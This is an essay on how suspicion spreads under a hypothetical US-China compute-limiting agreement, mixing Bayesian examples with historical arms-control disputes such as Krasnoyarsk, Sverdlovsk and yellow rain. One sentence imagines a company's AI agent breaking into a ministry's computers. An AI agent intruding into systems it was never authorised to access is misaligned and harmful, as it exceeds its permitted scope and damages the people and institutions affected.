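An unexplained finding at one data centre turns into general suspicion when the inspecting state treats it as evidence about the other government, not just about that site. Officials' opinion of a government affects how they interpret everything else it does. This inference can be reasonable, since a state that cheats in one place may be cheating elsewhere. But officials can easily take it too far, especially if they count the same evidence more than once.

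### From one site to a whole country

Suppose American officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that China is cheating on a compute agreement. Inspectors then find that a Chinese data centre is using more power than its declared work can explain. If such an anomaly is three times as likely when a country is cheating as when it is complying, the officials should triple the odds of cheating from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises the probability to about 14 per cent.

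An anomaly at one data centre should also make inspectors more suspicious of places where they have found nothing. Suppose that a cheating China would use one in five of its data centres for forbidden work. The anomaly then raises the chance that any other data centre is hiding something from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent, even for a building 1,000 kilometres away where nothing has changed.

The anomaly also changes how inspectors interpret old evidence. They may have blamed a clerk's mistake when some chips went missing last year, but a covert project now seems a little more likely. They will interpret new anomalies less generously too, and the table shows how much their initial level of suspicion matters.

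| Suspicion before | After one anomaly | After three independent anomalies | After three reports of the same anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 59% | 14% |
| 40% | 67% | 95% | 67% |

### Counting evidence twice

Three anomalies are independent if they have no common cause other than cheating. An odd power reading in one province, missing chips in another and a warning from an engineer at a third site might be independent. If so, together they would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to 59 per cent. If a single faulty sensor set off three alarms, suspicion should still be only 14 per cent.

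Shared causes are often harder to spot than a faulty sensor. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant under different code names. A satellite analyst who hears about the power reading may recheck the building and notice its warm roof, but a failing cooling pump could explain both the heat and the extra power. Treating such reports as independent is one of the main ways that suspicion grows beyond what the evidence supports. Officials who did so would think China was probably cheating when the real chance was about one in seven.

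Old evidence can cause the same mistake. Officials who have just moved from 5 to 14 per cent might look again at last year's missing chips, find them more suspicious than before and count them as further evidence. But their original 5 per cent already took those chips into account. Counting them again would raise the figure to 32 per cent, although nobody had learned anything new.

Leaving out clean results also exaggerates suspicion. Suppose that a check produces an anomaly 30 per cent of the time in a cheating country and 10 per cent of the time in an honest one. A minister who initially sees a 5 per cent chance that a country is cheating should lower that estimate to less than 2 per cent after one anomaly and nine clean checks. If the briefing mentioned only the anomaly, the minister would instead raise the estimate to 14 per cent.

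### What officials expect to see

Officials rarely do these sums, and their expectations influence what they notice. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. *Perception*, a chapter in Richards Heuer's textbook for CIA analysts, describes a similar test using drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who started with the man kept seeing a man long after a newcomer would have seen a woman.

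Jervis does not think this is always irrational, because nobody could function if they revised their beliefs after every odd fact. He points out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, was no more open-minded about the evidence than Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into the view they already held.

Jervis also proposes that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. He bases this on historical examples rather than a systematic count. The tendency to overestimate coordination matters a great deal for AI because private companies own most of the chips. If a Chinese company hid smuggled chips from everyone, including its own government, American officials might see a state plan. Chinese officials might make the same mistake about an American company whose AI agent had broken into a ministry's computers.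 Each government knows how badly its own agencies and companies coordinate, but it sees mostly the results of the other's decisions.

A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments may increasingly see AI system failures as "hostile intent". According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were once nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons, even though AI was then widely known to be unreliable.

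### Pressures inside governments

Missing a covert project may end an analyst's career, while a false alarm may only annoy a few colleagues. If a miss would harm the analyst 20 times as much as a false alarm, it makes sense for the analyst to raise the alarm whenever the chance of cheating is above about 5 per cent. A minister who takes every such warning to mean "probably cheating" will be badly misled. Jervis notes that some officials feel it is their job to be suspicious of other states, and that many believe they are "playing it safe" when they assume hostility in doubtful cases.

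Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. An intelligence agency that has intercepted a call about hidden chips may be unable to share the recording without revealing how it listens. Without the recording, the accused government cannot explain what the caller meant and can only issue a general denial, which a guilty government would also do. Secrecy also makes it harder for allies to find out that their seemingly separate warnings came from the same source.

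Even a government that knows what it is accused of may struggle to prove that a covert project does not exist. Suppose the other side thinks there is a 14 per cent chance of a hidden data centre, which could equally be at any of 20 places. Searching one place and finding nothing lowers that chance only to 13 per cent. Inspectors would have to search 13 or 14 places without finding anything before it fell back to about 5 per cent. Finding the cause of the original anomaly would be much quicker. If a broken pump fully accounted for the power reading, there would be no more reason to search.

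Domestic opponents of an agreement may not wait for that. Someone could leak an early assessment that mentions the power reading but not its possible innocent causes. An American president who asked for patience would then look weak, and explaining the doubts might require revealing secret sources. In China, a leaked American demand for more access would help officials who already regard inspections as espionage. A hard line would be politically easier for each government, whatever its experts thought of the evidence.

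Some pressures lead governments to react too little. Officials who spent years negotiating an agreement have reason to accept weak excuses for the other side's behavior, because the agreement's collapse would be their failure too. Jervis advises leaders not to let an agency's standing depend on one theory about a rival. An office that exists to preserve the agreement has an interest in not finding cheating, and the opposite is true of an office that exists to catch it.

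### How much suspicion an agreement can survive

A government does not need to be certain of cheating before it gives up on cooperation. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model with simple payoffs. A well-meaning state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates and the other exploits it. If its trust is *t*, and it expects only a well-meaning partner to cooperate, then cooperating is worthwhile when:

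2*t* − (1 − *t*) ≥ *t*

This means *t* must be at least one half. If we treat suspicion of cheating as the opposite of trust, one anomaly would end cooperation for a state that started at 40 per cent suspicion, but not for one that started at 5 per cent. Three alarms from one faulty sensor could also end cooperation if officials mistook them for independent evidence.

The level of trust a state needs to keep cooperating depends on how much it stands to lose. If being exploited meant a loss of 9 instead of 1, it would need 90 per cent trust, so an anomaly that raised its suspicion from 5 to 14 per cent would be enough to stop it cooperating. Jervis (1978) writes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states that could withstand being cheated need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. When Americans debated whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the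 country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. A government that believes a few months' lead in AI could be decisive is in the supporters' position and will find even weak evidence hard to ignore.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can rebuild trust by taking risks that an untrustworthy state would avoid. In his model, the two sides first cooperate on something smaller. If too little is at stake, a hostile state will cooperate too, to exploit the other side's trust later. If too much is at stake, a well-meaning state will be too afraid to try. When the stakes are between these extremes, only well-meaning states cooperate, so cooperation is good evidence of good intentions. Under an AI agreement, a state might open one important data centre to unusually close inspection. Inspection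 would put some of an honest state's secrets at risk, but it might expose a cheating state's covert project.

In theory, a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game for small sums. The computer secretly gave each player payoffs that made them well-meaning or hostile, and told both players the odds that their partner was well-meaning. Pairs of well-meaning players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate, as Kydd's model predicts.

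But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each partner had only a one-in-three chance of being well-meaning, pairs in which both were well-meaning still ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with moderate first-round stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, which have more time and expert advice. However, the players saw each other's moves accurately, while a government reading a power meter may misread what the other side is doing. The experiment suggests that dealing with an anomaly early is better than relying on rebuilding trust later.

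### When each side confirms the other's fear

Under mutual inspection, one government's suspicion can spread to the other, which treats the first government's response as evidence. Jervis describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose state A keeps spare chips ready in case the agreement fails. To state B, this looks like preparation to break the agreement, so B readies its own chips. A then concludes that it was right to worry.

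The effect is stronger when leaders assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that NATO was aimed only at armed aggression. He suggested that any country that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A state that reasons this way treats the other side's fear as proof of guilt.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a mathematical model to show how a single mistake can trap two peaceful states, A and B, in conflict. The states take turns moving first, and occasionally one mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If B makes this mistake, it becomes more suspicious and makes a hostile move on its next turn. A does not know that B misread its earlier move, so it takes B's hostility as a sign of bad intentions and responds in kind, which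 seems to confirm B's suspicion. Under some conditions, neither state ever tries peace again.

The result is different if both sides can see the mistake. A then understands why B has turned hostile and does not become more suspicious. It keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly, and the two eventually return to peace. Secret evidence is therefore dangerous even when accurate, because the accused state cannot tell whether its accuser is hostile or mistaken.

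The model also shows why rare errors can do more damage than common ones. Suppose a state starts with 5 per cent suspicion and always recognises a hostile move. If it also mistakes one peaceful move in ten for a hostile one, seeing a hostile move raises its suspicion to 34 per cent. If it mistakes only one peaceful move in 100, the same observation raises its suspicion to 84 per cent. Better sensors would cause fewer false alarms under an AI agreement, but officials would have better reason to believe each one.

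In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's heavily simplified model, states care only about the immediate result of each move and cannot ask each other what happened. Real governments can ask, although a suspicious government may not believe the answer.

### From a power reading to a suspended inspection

In this hypothetical scenario, China and the United States have both agreed to limit compute and admit inspectors, and neither is cheating.

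1. A cooling pump starts to fail at a declared data centre in China. American inspectors notice that the site is using 6 per cent more power than its declared work should need.
2. The operator checks its records in a hurry and says that nothing is wrong. A week later it blames the cooling system. The new answer is correct, but to the Americans it sounds like a cover story.
3. American analysts find a satellite image that shows extra heat above the building, and reopen an old case of missing chips. A briefing in Washington lists three signs of cheating, although the pump caused two of them and officials had already taken the third into account.
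4. The United States asks to visit four more data centres at short notice. As a precaution, it also tells American companies to prepare reserve chips for a large training run, which the agreement allows them to do.
5. Chinese officials know that they are not cheating. They see a demand for access to four sites, one of them next to a military base, and American companies preparing to train a larger model. They suspect that the power reading is an excuse for spying and that the United States is getting ready for a breakout.
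6. China delays the visits and moves some unrelated military equipment out of the site next to the base. American satellites photograph the lorries.
7. Someone in Washington leaks the photographs. Members of Congress say that China is removing evidence, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of slander.
8. The United States cancels the next Chinese visit to a data centre in Texas until its own inspectors get access. China then suspends all inspections.

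By the end, both governments have some reason to be more suspicious, and less chance of finding out whether they are right. Jervis notes that inspection can ease the security dilemma by calming immediate fears and warning of future dangers. Here the two governments lose those benefits as their suspicions grow.

The best opportunity to stop the process came at step 3, before either side had taken precautions against the other. An engineer could have examined the pump, and inspectors could have checked a random sample of the operator's stored records, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes. The pump could not have affected those records, so if they had matched the declared work, the power reading would have looked much less alarming.

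### When suspicion is justified

If China had been cheating in this scenario, the operator's changed story, the delayed visits and the lorries would all have been genuine warnings, and an American government that blamed the pump would have been fooled. Jervis thought that writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misunderstanding had assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting only out of fear. He also warned that leaders who are very alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. Many British leaders made this mistake about Hitler, partly because they believed that misunderstandings had helped to cause the First World War.

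Explaining away every anomaly is as much a mathematical error as counting one anomaly three times. Suppose that inspectors find five independent anomalies over five years, each three times as likely if the other state is cheating as if it is complying, and no clean results to offset them. Together, the anomalies should raise the estimated probability of cheating from 5 per cent to 93 per cent. If officials close each case and return to 5 per cent before the next, their estimate will never exceed 14 per cent. Jervis proposes that people find it easier to dismiss evidence against their beliefs when it arrives bit by bit. A cheating state could exploit this by breaking the agreement in small steps, each with a plausible excuse.

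Good behaviour can also mislead. According to *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, a state that strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate. This is useful in the short term, but it makes their cooperation weaker evidence of what they want. A country might follow an AI agreement for years under strict inspection while planning to break it as soon as it safely could.

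Researchers also disagree about how often peaceful states fall into conflict by mistake. In earlier work on a single encounter between states, Kydd found that such mistakes account for only a small share of conflicts, especially when information is good, so a state that sees hostility usually faces a hostile rival. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when states meet repeatedly and remember only the most recent events. Better information makes mistakes rarer, but each one starts a longer conflict, so the total time spent in conflict does not fall towards zero. Governments keep archives, but new leaders often know much more about the latest quarrel than about how it began.

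Jervis suggests deciding in advance what evidence would count for and against a belief about another state. Before the first inspection, for example, American officials could write down how many power anomalies they would expect from an honest China in a year, and Chinese officials could do the same for the United States. He also recommends choosing people who really hold the unpopular view to argue for it. While an agreement was going well, that would mean employing someone who believed the other side was cheating, and after an alarm, someone who believed there was an innocent cause, such as a broken pump, and would look for it.

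## When was the suspicion right, and what followed?

In each of the four disputes below, one side suspected another state of breaking an arms agreement and was right, or very probably right. The cases were chosen for that outcome, so they can't show how often suspicion is justified, but they do show how long the truth took to come out and what happened to the agreements in the meantime.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

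The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles, so that neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation. It also allowed each country to build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, and because large radars take years to build, one in the wrong place might be the first sign of a forbidden national defence.

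In July 1983 American analysts found such a radar in satellite images of Siberia, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across eastern Siberia, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's then-secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). The analysts compared it with similar sites and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Construction had therefore gone unnoticed for some time, even though the receiver building was about 86 metres high.

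Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its shape suggested otherwise. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. An older satellite-tracking system used antennas at four different angles to cover the sky, and the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences leaned at 25 degrees.

American officials widely agreed that the radar was illegal but argued about its purpose. Richard Perle of the Defense Department said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that some analysts thought it poorly suited to that job, partly because an enemy could easily destroy it (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). By June 1986 the CIA had worked out that the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviet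 Union had put it inland to be near transport and save money. The agency did not declassify its report of this finding until 2000 (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts who later gave much the same explanation. Building at a legal site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have meant brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper place. The Americans who called the radar a violation were therefore right, but those who saw it as the start of a nationwide missile defence were probably wrong.

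Soviet officials knew the radar broke the ABM Treaty well before they admitted it. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar "contradicts" the treaty. In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to take members of Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The Soviet government then spent two years trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. In July 1988, for example, it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Americans insisted on demolition without conditions.

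On 23 October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier about bargaining over the radar. Shevardnadze also said the admission gave Moscow the right to demand a clear answer about American radars in Greenland and England, which it considered illegal.

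The dispute did more harm to other agreements than to the ABM Treaty. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT agreements' limits on long-range nuclear weapons. His statement (Reagan Library, 1986) cited the radar along with a new missile and encrypted test data. He also called SALT II "fundamentally flawed", so the violations may have strengthened his case for something he already wanted to do. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (American Presidency Project), Reagan treated the radar as evidence about Soviet good faith in general, arguing that the Soviet Union had been planning to break one treaty while negotiating another.

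In May 1988 a presidential directive ruled out signing any strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union had dismantled or destroyed the station, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But Reagan had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty five months earlier, while the dispute was unresolved. After the Soviet admission, the two countries completed a strategic arms treaty in 1991. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences of its own.

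### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the first public sign that the Soviet Union might be breaking it was an accident. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Reports reached the Western press early the next year. Soviet officials said people had eaten or handled infected meat, but American agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory.

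The meat story was reasonable. Anthrax had been present in the region since before 1917, and farm animals south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to investigate, and several of his future co-authors thought the doctors had made a plausible case but needed more evidence.

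Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues gathered that evidence on visits to the city in 1992 and 1993 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of the dead drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April 1979. Sixty had probably been within a strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology compound.

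The researchers could also date the release. Five of the victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it, which began on Monday 2 April. From then until the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The animal deaths in the Soviet account had therefore happened, but the same cloud had infected the animals.

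The cloud probably held no more than about a gram of spores, and perhaps only a few milligrams. Fifteen years after the spores escaped, the study proved that they came from the compound, but not what the staff had been doing there. The convention allows work on vaccines, and officials at the compound said they had been improving one. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

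### Inspectors who came home unconvinced

Proof of a weapons programme came mostly from defectors. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union had set up in 1973 as civilian cover for work on biological weapons. David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States already had an impressive body of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik to get their leaders' attention. Kelly, a British microbiologist, went on all the visits that followed, so he knew them well but was not neutral.

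George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to visit. Negotiating the details took months, which the Soviet side used to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. When the experts toured four institutes in January 1991, their hosts kept them out of some laboratories by claiming quarantine. At one institute, technicians said they were studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At another, the hosts said machines for milling powder were for grinding salt.

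Soviet experts visited four American sites that December. They saw crumbling storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, left over from a programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. They concluded that the United States had mothballed its capability rather than given it up. Kelly considers that conclusion an obvious attempt to match the Western charge, and the evidence favours his view. But some of the equipment still worked, including a test range in Utah that the Americans had used for defensive research, so even an honest inspector might have had questions.

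In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to non-military sites. In 1993 and 1994 the Western teams found signs of large-scale production since 1975, in hardened buildings with room for filling weapons, but no conclusive proof. Russian teams visited two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease centre in the United States, and a company in Liverpool that had packaged anthrax vaccine.

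These visits settled little, partly because rules drawn up in 1994 limited each stop to two days, and Russia used a legal definition of a "site" to keep visitors out of suspicious buildings next door. The Western teams reported only to Washington and London, so their hosts had no findings to answer. Managed access made matters worse, because the visitors judged each restriction together with the explanations they had already disbelieved. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The process lapsed in 1996 with a Russian letter that the Americans did not answer.

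Kelly thinks the demand for reciprocity weakened the inquiry by drawing attention away from Russia, though it also kept the visits going. The demand also angered the pharmaceutical industry. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. The industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a system of inspections for the convention, which made later violations harder to detect.

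The convention survived. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons, so leaving would have gained it little. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), however, senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, and the military institutes remained closed to outsiders.

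### North Korea's missing plutonium

In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from having nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The agency's director general told the UN Security Council that North Korea had said it separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990 (IAEA (1993)). The declared amount was about 90 grams.

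Inspectors took samples to check this. Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves liquid waste, and plutonium and waste from the same batch should have matching chemical fingerprints. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the samples did not match, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. They also suggested at least three rounds of separation, between 1989 and 1991. Meanwhile, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a kind used to store nuclear waste. A history published on a United Nations website says North Korea had planted trees to disguise them.

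North Korea stood by its declaration and refused to open the two buildings, saying they were military. An honest state might have refused for the same reason, but this refusal came on top of laboratory results and satellite images whose only obvious common cause was concealment.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a power it had not used before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, recorded at the time that North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The threat to leave came only about ten months after the first inspection.

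The IAEA formally found that it could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, a narrower claim than accusing it of building a bomb. Without access to the waste, the agency could not tell whether North Korea had hidden a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plutonium plants but left the question of past production for later. That deal collapsed in 2002. Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003) describes North Korea's determination to run its nuclear plants without inspectors. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

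The test confirmed that North Korea had come to want a bomb, but outsiders have never established how much plutonium it had hidden in 1992. North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty. Its concealment and Iraq's also persuaded other governments to give the IAEA more power, through a 1997 model agreement that lets inspectors see more sites and collect more samples.

### The missile that Russia said was legal

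Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty's ban began at a range of 500 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the violation. It had fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test might have passed as legal, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could be fired from a mobile ground launcher to a prohibited range.

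The Obama administration briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The administration publicly accused Russia in July 2014 without describing the missile or the evidence. Russia denied the charge and complained that it had received no details. American officials say they were more specific in private. According to an article making the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), they raised the matter more than thirty times and gave Russia the dates and coordinates of the tests.

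The United States published the missile's Russian name only in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said its range was below 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher, a canister and drawings, but not the missile, and the Americans dismissed the event as selective (PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*). A visit could not have settled the matter anyway, because inspecting a parked missile does not show how far missiles of that type have flown.

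Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty. From July 2014 it objected to the American MK-41 launchers planned for a missile defence site in Romania, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Navy ships use the same type of launcher to fire cruise missiles, but the United States replied that the land version could not. Less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an MK-41. The Pentagon said that the system was different from the one in Romania, but the test made the Russian complaint look more plausible.

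The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice. NATO had said that Russia would bear sole responsibility for the treaty's end unless it verifiably destroyed its 9M729 systems. Russia has never admitted the violation, and no neutral body has ruled on it, but later evidence supports the American accusation. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, and quoted a Ukrainian military official as saying that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

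Neither government was very attached to the treaty by the end. In 2007 Russia had threatened to leave, and Krepon speculates that its generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded. Many American officials disliked a ban that did not apply to China. The collapse did not immediately end New START, the two countries' other main nuclear agreement, which they extended for five years in 2021.

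### Why some agreements survived

| Violation | First outside evidence | How far it was resolved | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite images, 1983 | Soviet admission in 1989 | Lasted until 2002 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Russian admission in 1992, later retracted | Still in force |
| North Korean plutonium | Samples, 1992 | Full amount never established | North Korea left in 2003; others stayed |
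| 9M729 missile | US intelligence, by 2011 | No Russian admission | Ended in 2019 |

Finding the first evidence usually took much less time than settling the dispute. The main exception is the biological programme. Biopreparat had existed for 16 years before Pasechnik, an insider, described it. Its institutes had plausible civilian purposes, and so would a data centre hiding forbidden work. An undeclared data centre with its own power plant would be more like the radar, which was illegal because of where it stood and which way it faced. An agreement that forbids things visible from outside would therefore give a cheating state less room to argue.

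More evidence did not reliably lead to an admission. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar when Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms and could not get one otherwise. Russia had no comparable reason to give up the 9M729 missile, and it kept the missile even after American officials supplied the coordinates of its tests.

The consequences also depended on how dangerous the violation was, more than on the treaty's text. The radar plainly broke the ABM Treaty, but the Soviet Union never finished it and it would have been easy to bomb, so the United States could safely wait six years. North Korea's undeclared plutonium might have been enough for a weapon, and in 1994 American officials considered air strikes.

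Governments might treat violations of an AI agreement in the same way. A hidden hall of 1,000 older chips would violate the agreement, but the other country could probably keep the agreement going while the two sides argued. If the inspecting state instead found a hidden cluster large enough to train a leading model, and believed it had only a few months to respond, it could not wait six years for a foreign minister to admit the truth.

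## When was the suspicion wrong, and how was that found out?

Three of the four suspicions below turned out to be false, and the fourth, "yellow rain", was very probably false. Scientists settled one within days, but researchers still argue about another after 40 years.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Vietnam with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. This would have broken the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

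The first reports came from refugees. The CIA had armed Hmong villagers in Laos to fight the communists, and many fled to Thailand after the communists won. They described aircraft spraying a sticky yellow liquid that made people vomit blood, and they handed in leaves with yellow spots. By the end of 1981 they had reported 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union was involved in all three wars. An American military toxicologist noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of mould toxins. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then found three of these toxins in a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia.

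When Haig spoke, this was the only positive result, and no second laboratory had confirmed it. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) describes declassified memos from the weeks before the speech. Army medical intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to release the finding so soon, but they had heard it would leak anyway. A senior State Department official advised Haig to keep it from the press for the moment, to secure "the maximum impact".

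Four months after the speech, a British government scientist put a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to help the poison lodge in victims' lungs. But the pollen came from Southeast Asian plants, neighbouring spots on the same leaf contained different kinds of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them.

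Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, thought the spots were honeybee droppings. In March 1984 he went to Thailand with a Thai colleague and Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak. They saw wild bees, flying too high to be easily noticed, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Villagers in eastern China had seen similar showers in 1976, and some had also thought aircraft were spraying poison.

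The chemical evidence also proved unreliable. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes (Meselson and Robinson, 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins, traces of which may have contaminated its samples.

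From late 1983 a team from the US Defense and State Departments re-interviewed refugees. One man who had claimed to see six people die now said that others had told him about the attacks. A Hmong commander had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, and he had never seen one. Nobody ever recovered a shell or rocket with toxin on it.

Supporters of the charge answer that the toxins could have broken down before the samples were tested. Tucker reports that a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes can disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. The government laboratories tested many samples months after the alleged attacks. Meselson and Robinson reply that nobody has shown that the toxins would break down in the laboratories' storage conditions.

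In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer make the most detailed case that chemical weapons were used. They studied more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents and listed 766 alleged attacks. From 1979 to 1982, more than 60 per cent of refugee reports fitted other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. They also point out that bees would not explain the illnesses, the reports of colours other than yellow or the alleged attacks in Afghanistan. They conclude that someone used lethal chemicals or toxins, but cannot say which ones or who supplied them.

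They acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on the scores they gave each type of evidence. The match with known battles is also weaker evidence than it seems, because refugees caught in ordinary bombing would report attacks at the same times and places. In 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee to run the CIA, admitted that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

Accounts of the control samples, taken for comparison with those from alleged victims, contradict each other. Katz and Singer write that the American investigation found no trichothecenes in them, but Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from Army medical intelligence that lists 24 of 146 people in the control group as positive. If that report is right, finding trichothecenes in someone's blood did not show that anyone had attacked them. The contradiction is especially hard to resolve because the original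 samples no longer exist, so nobody can test them again.

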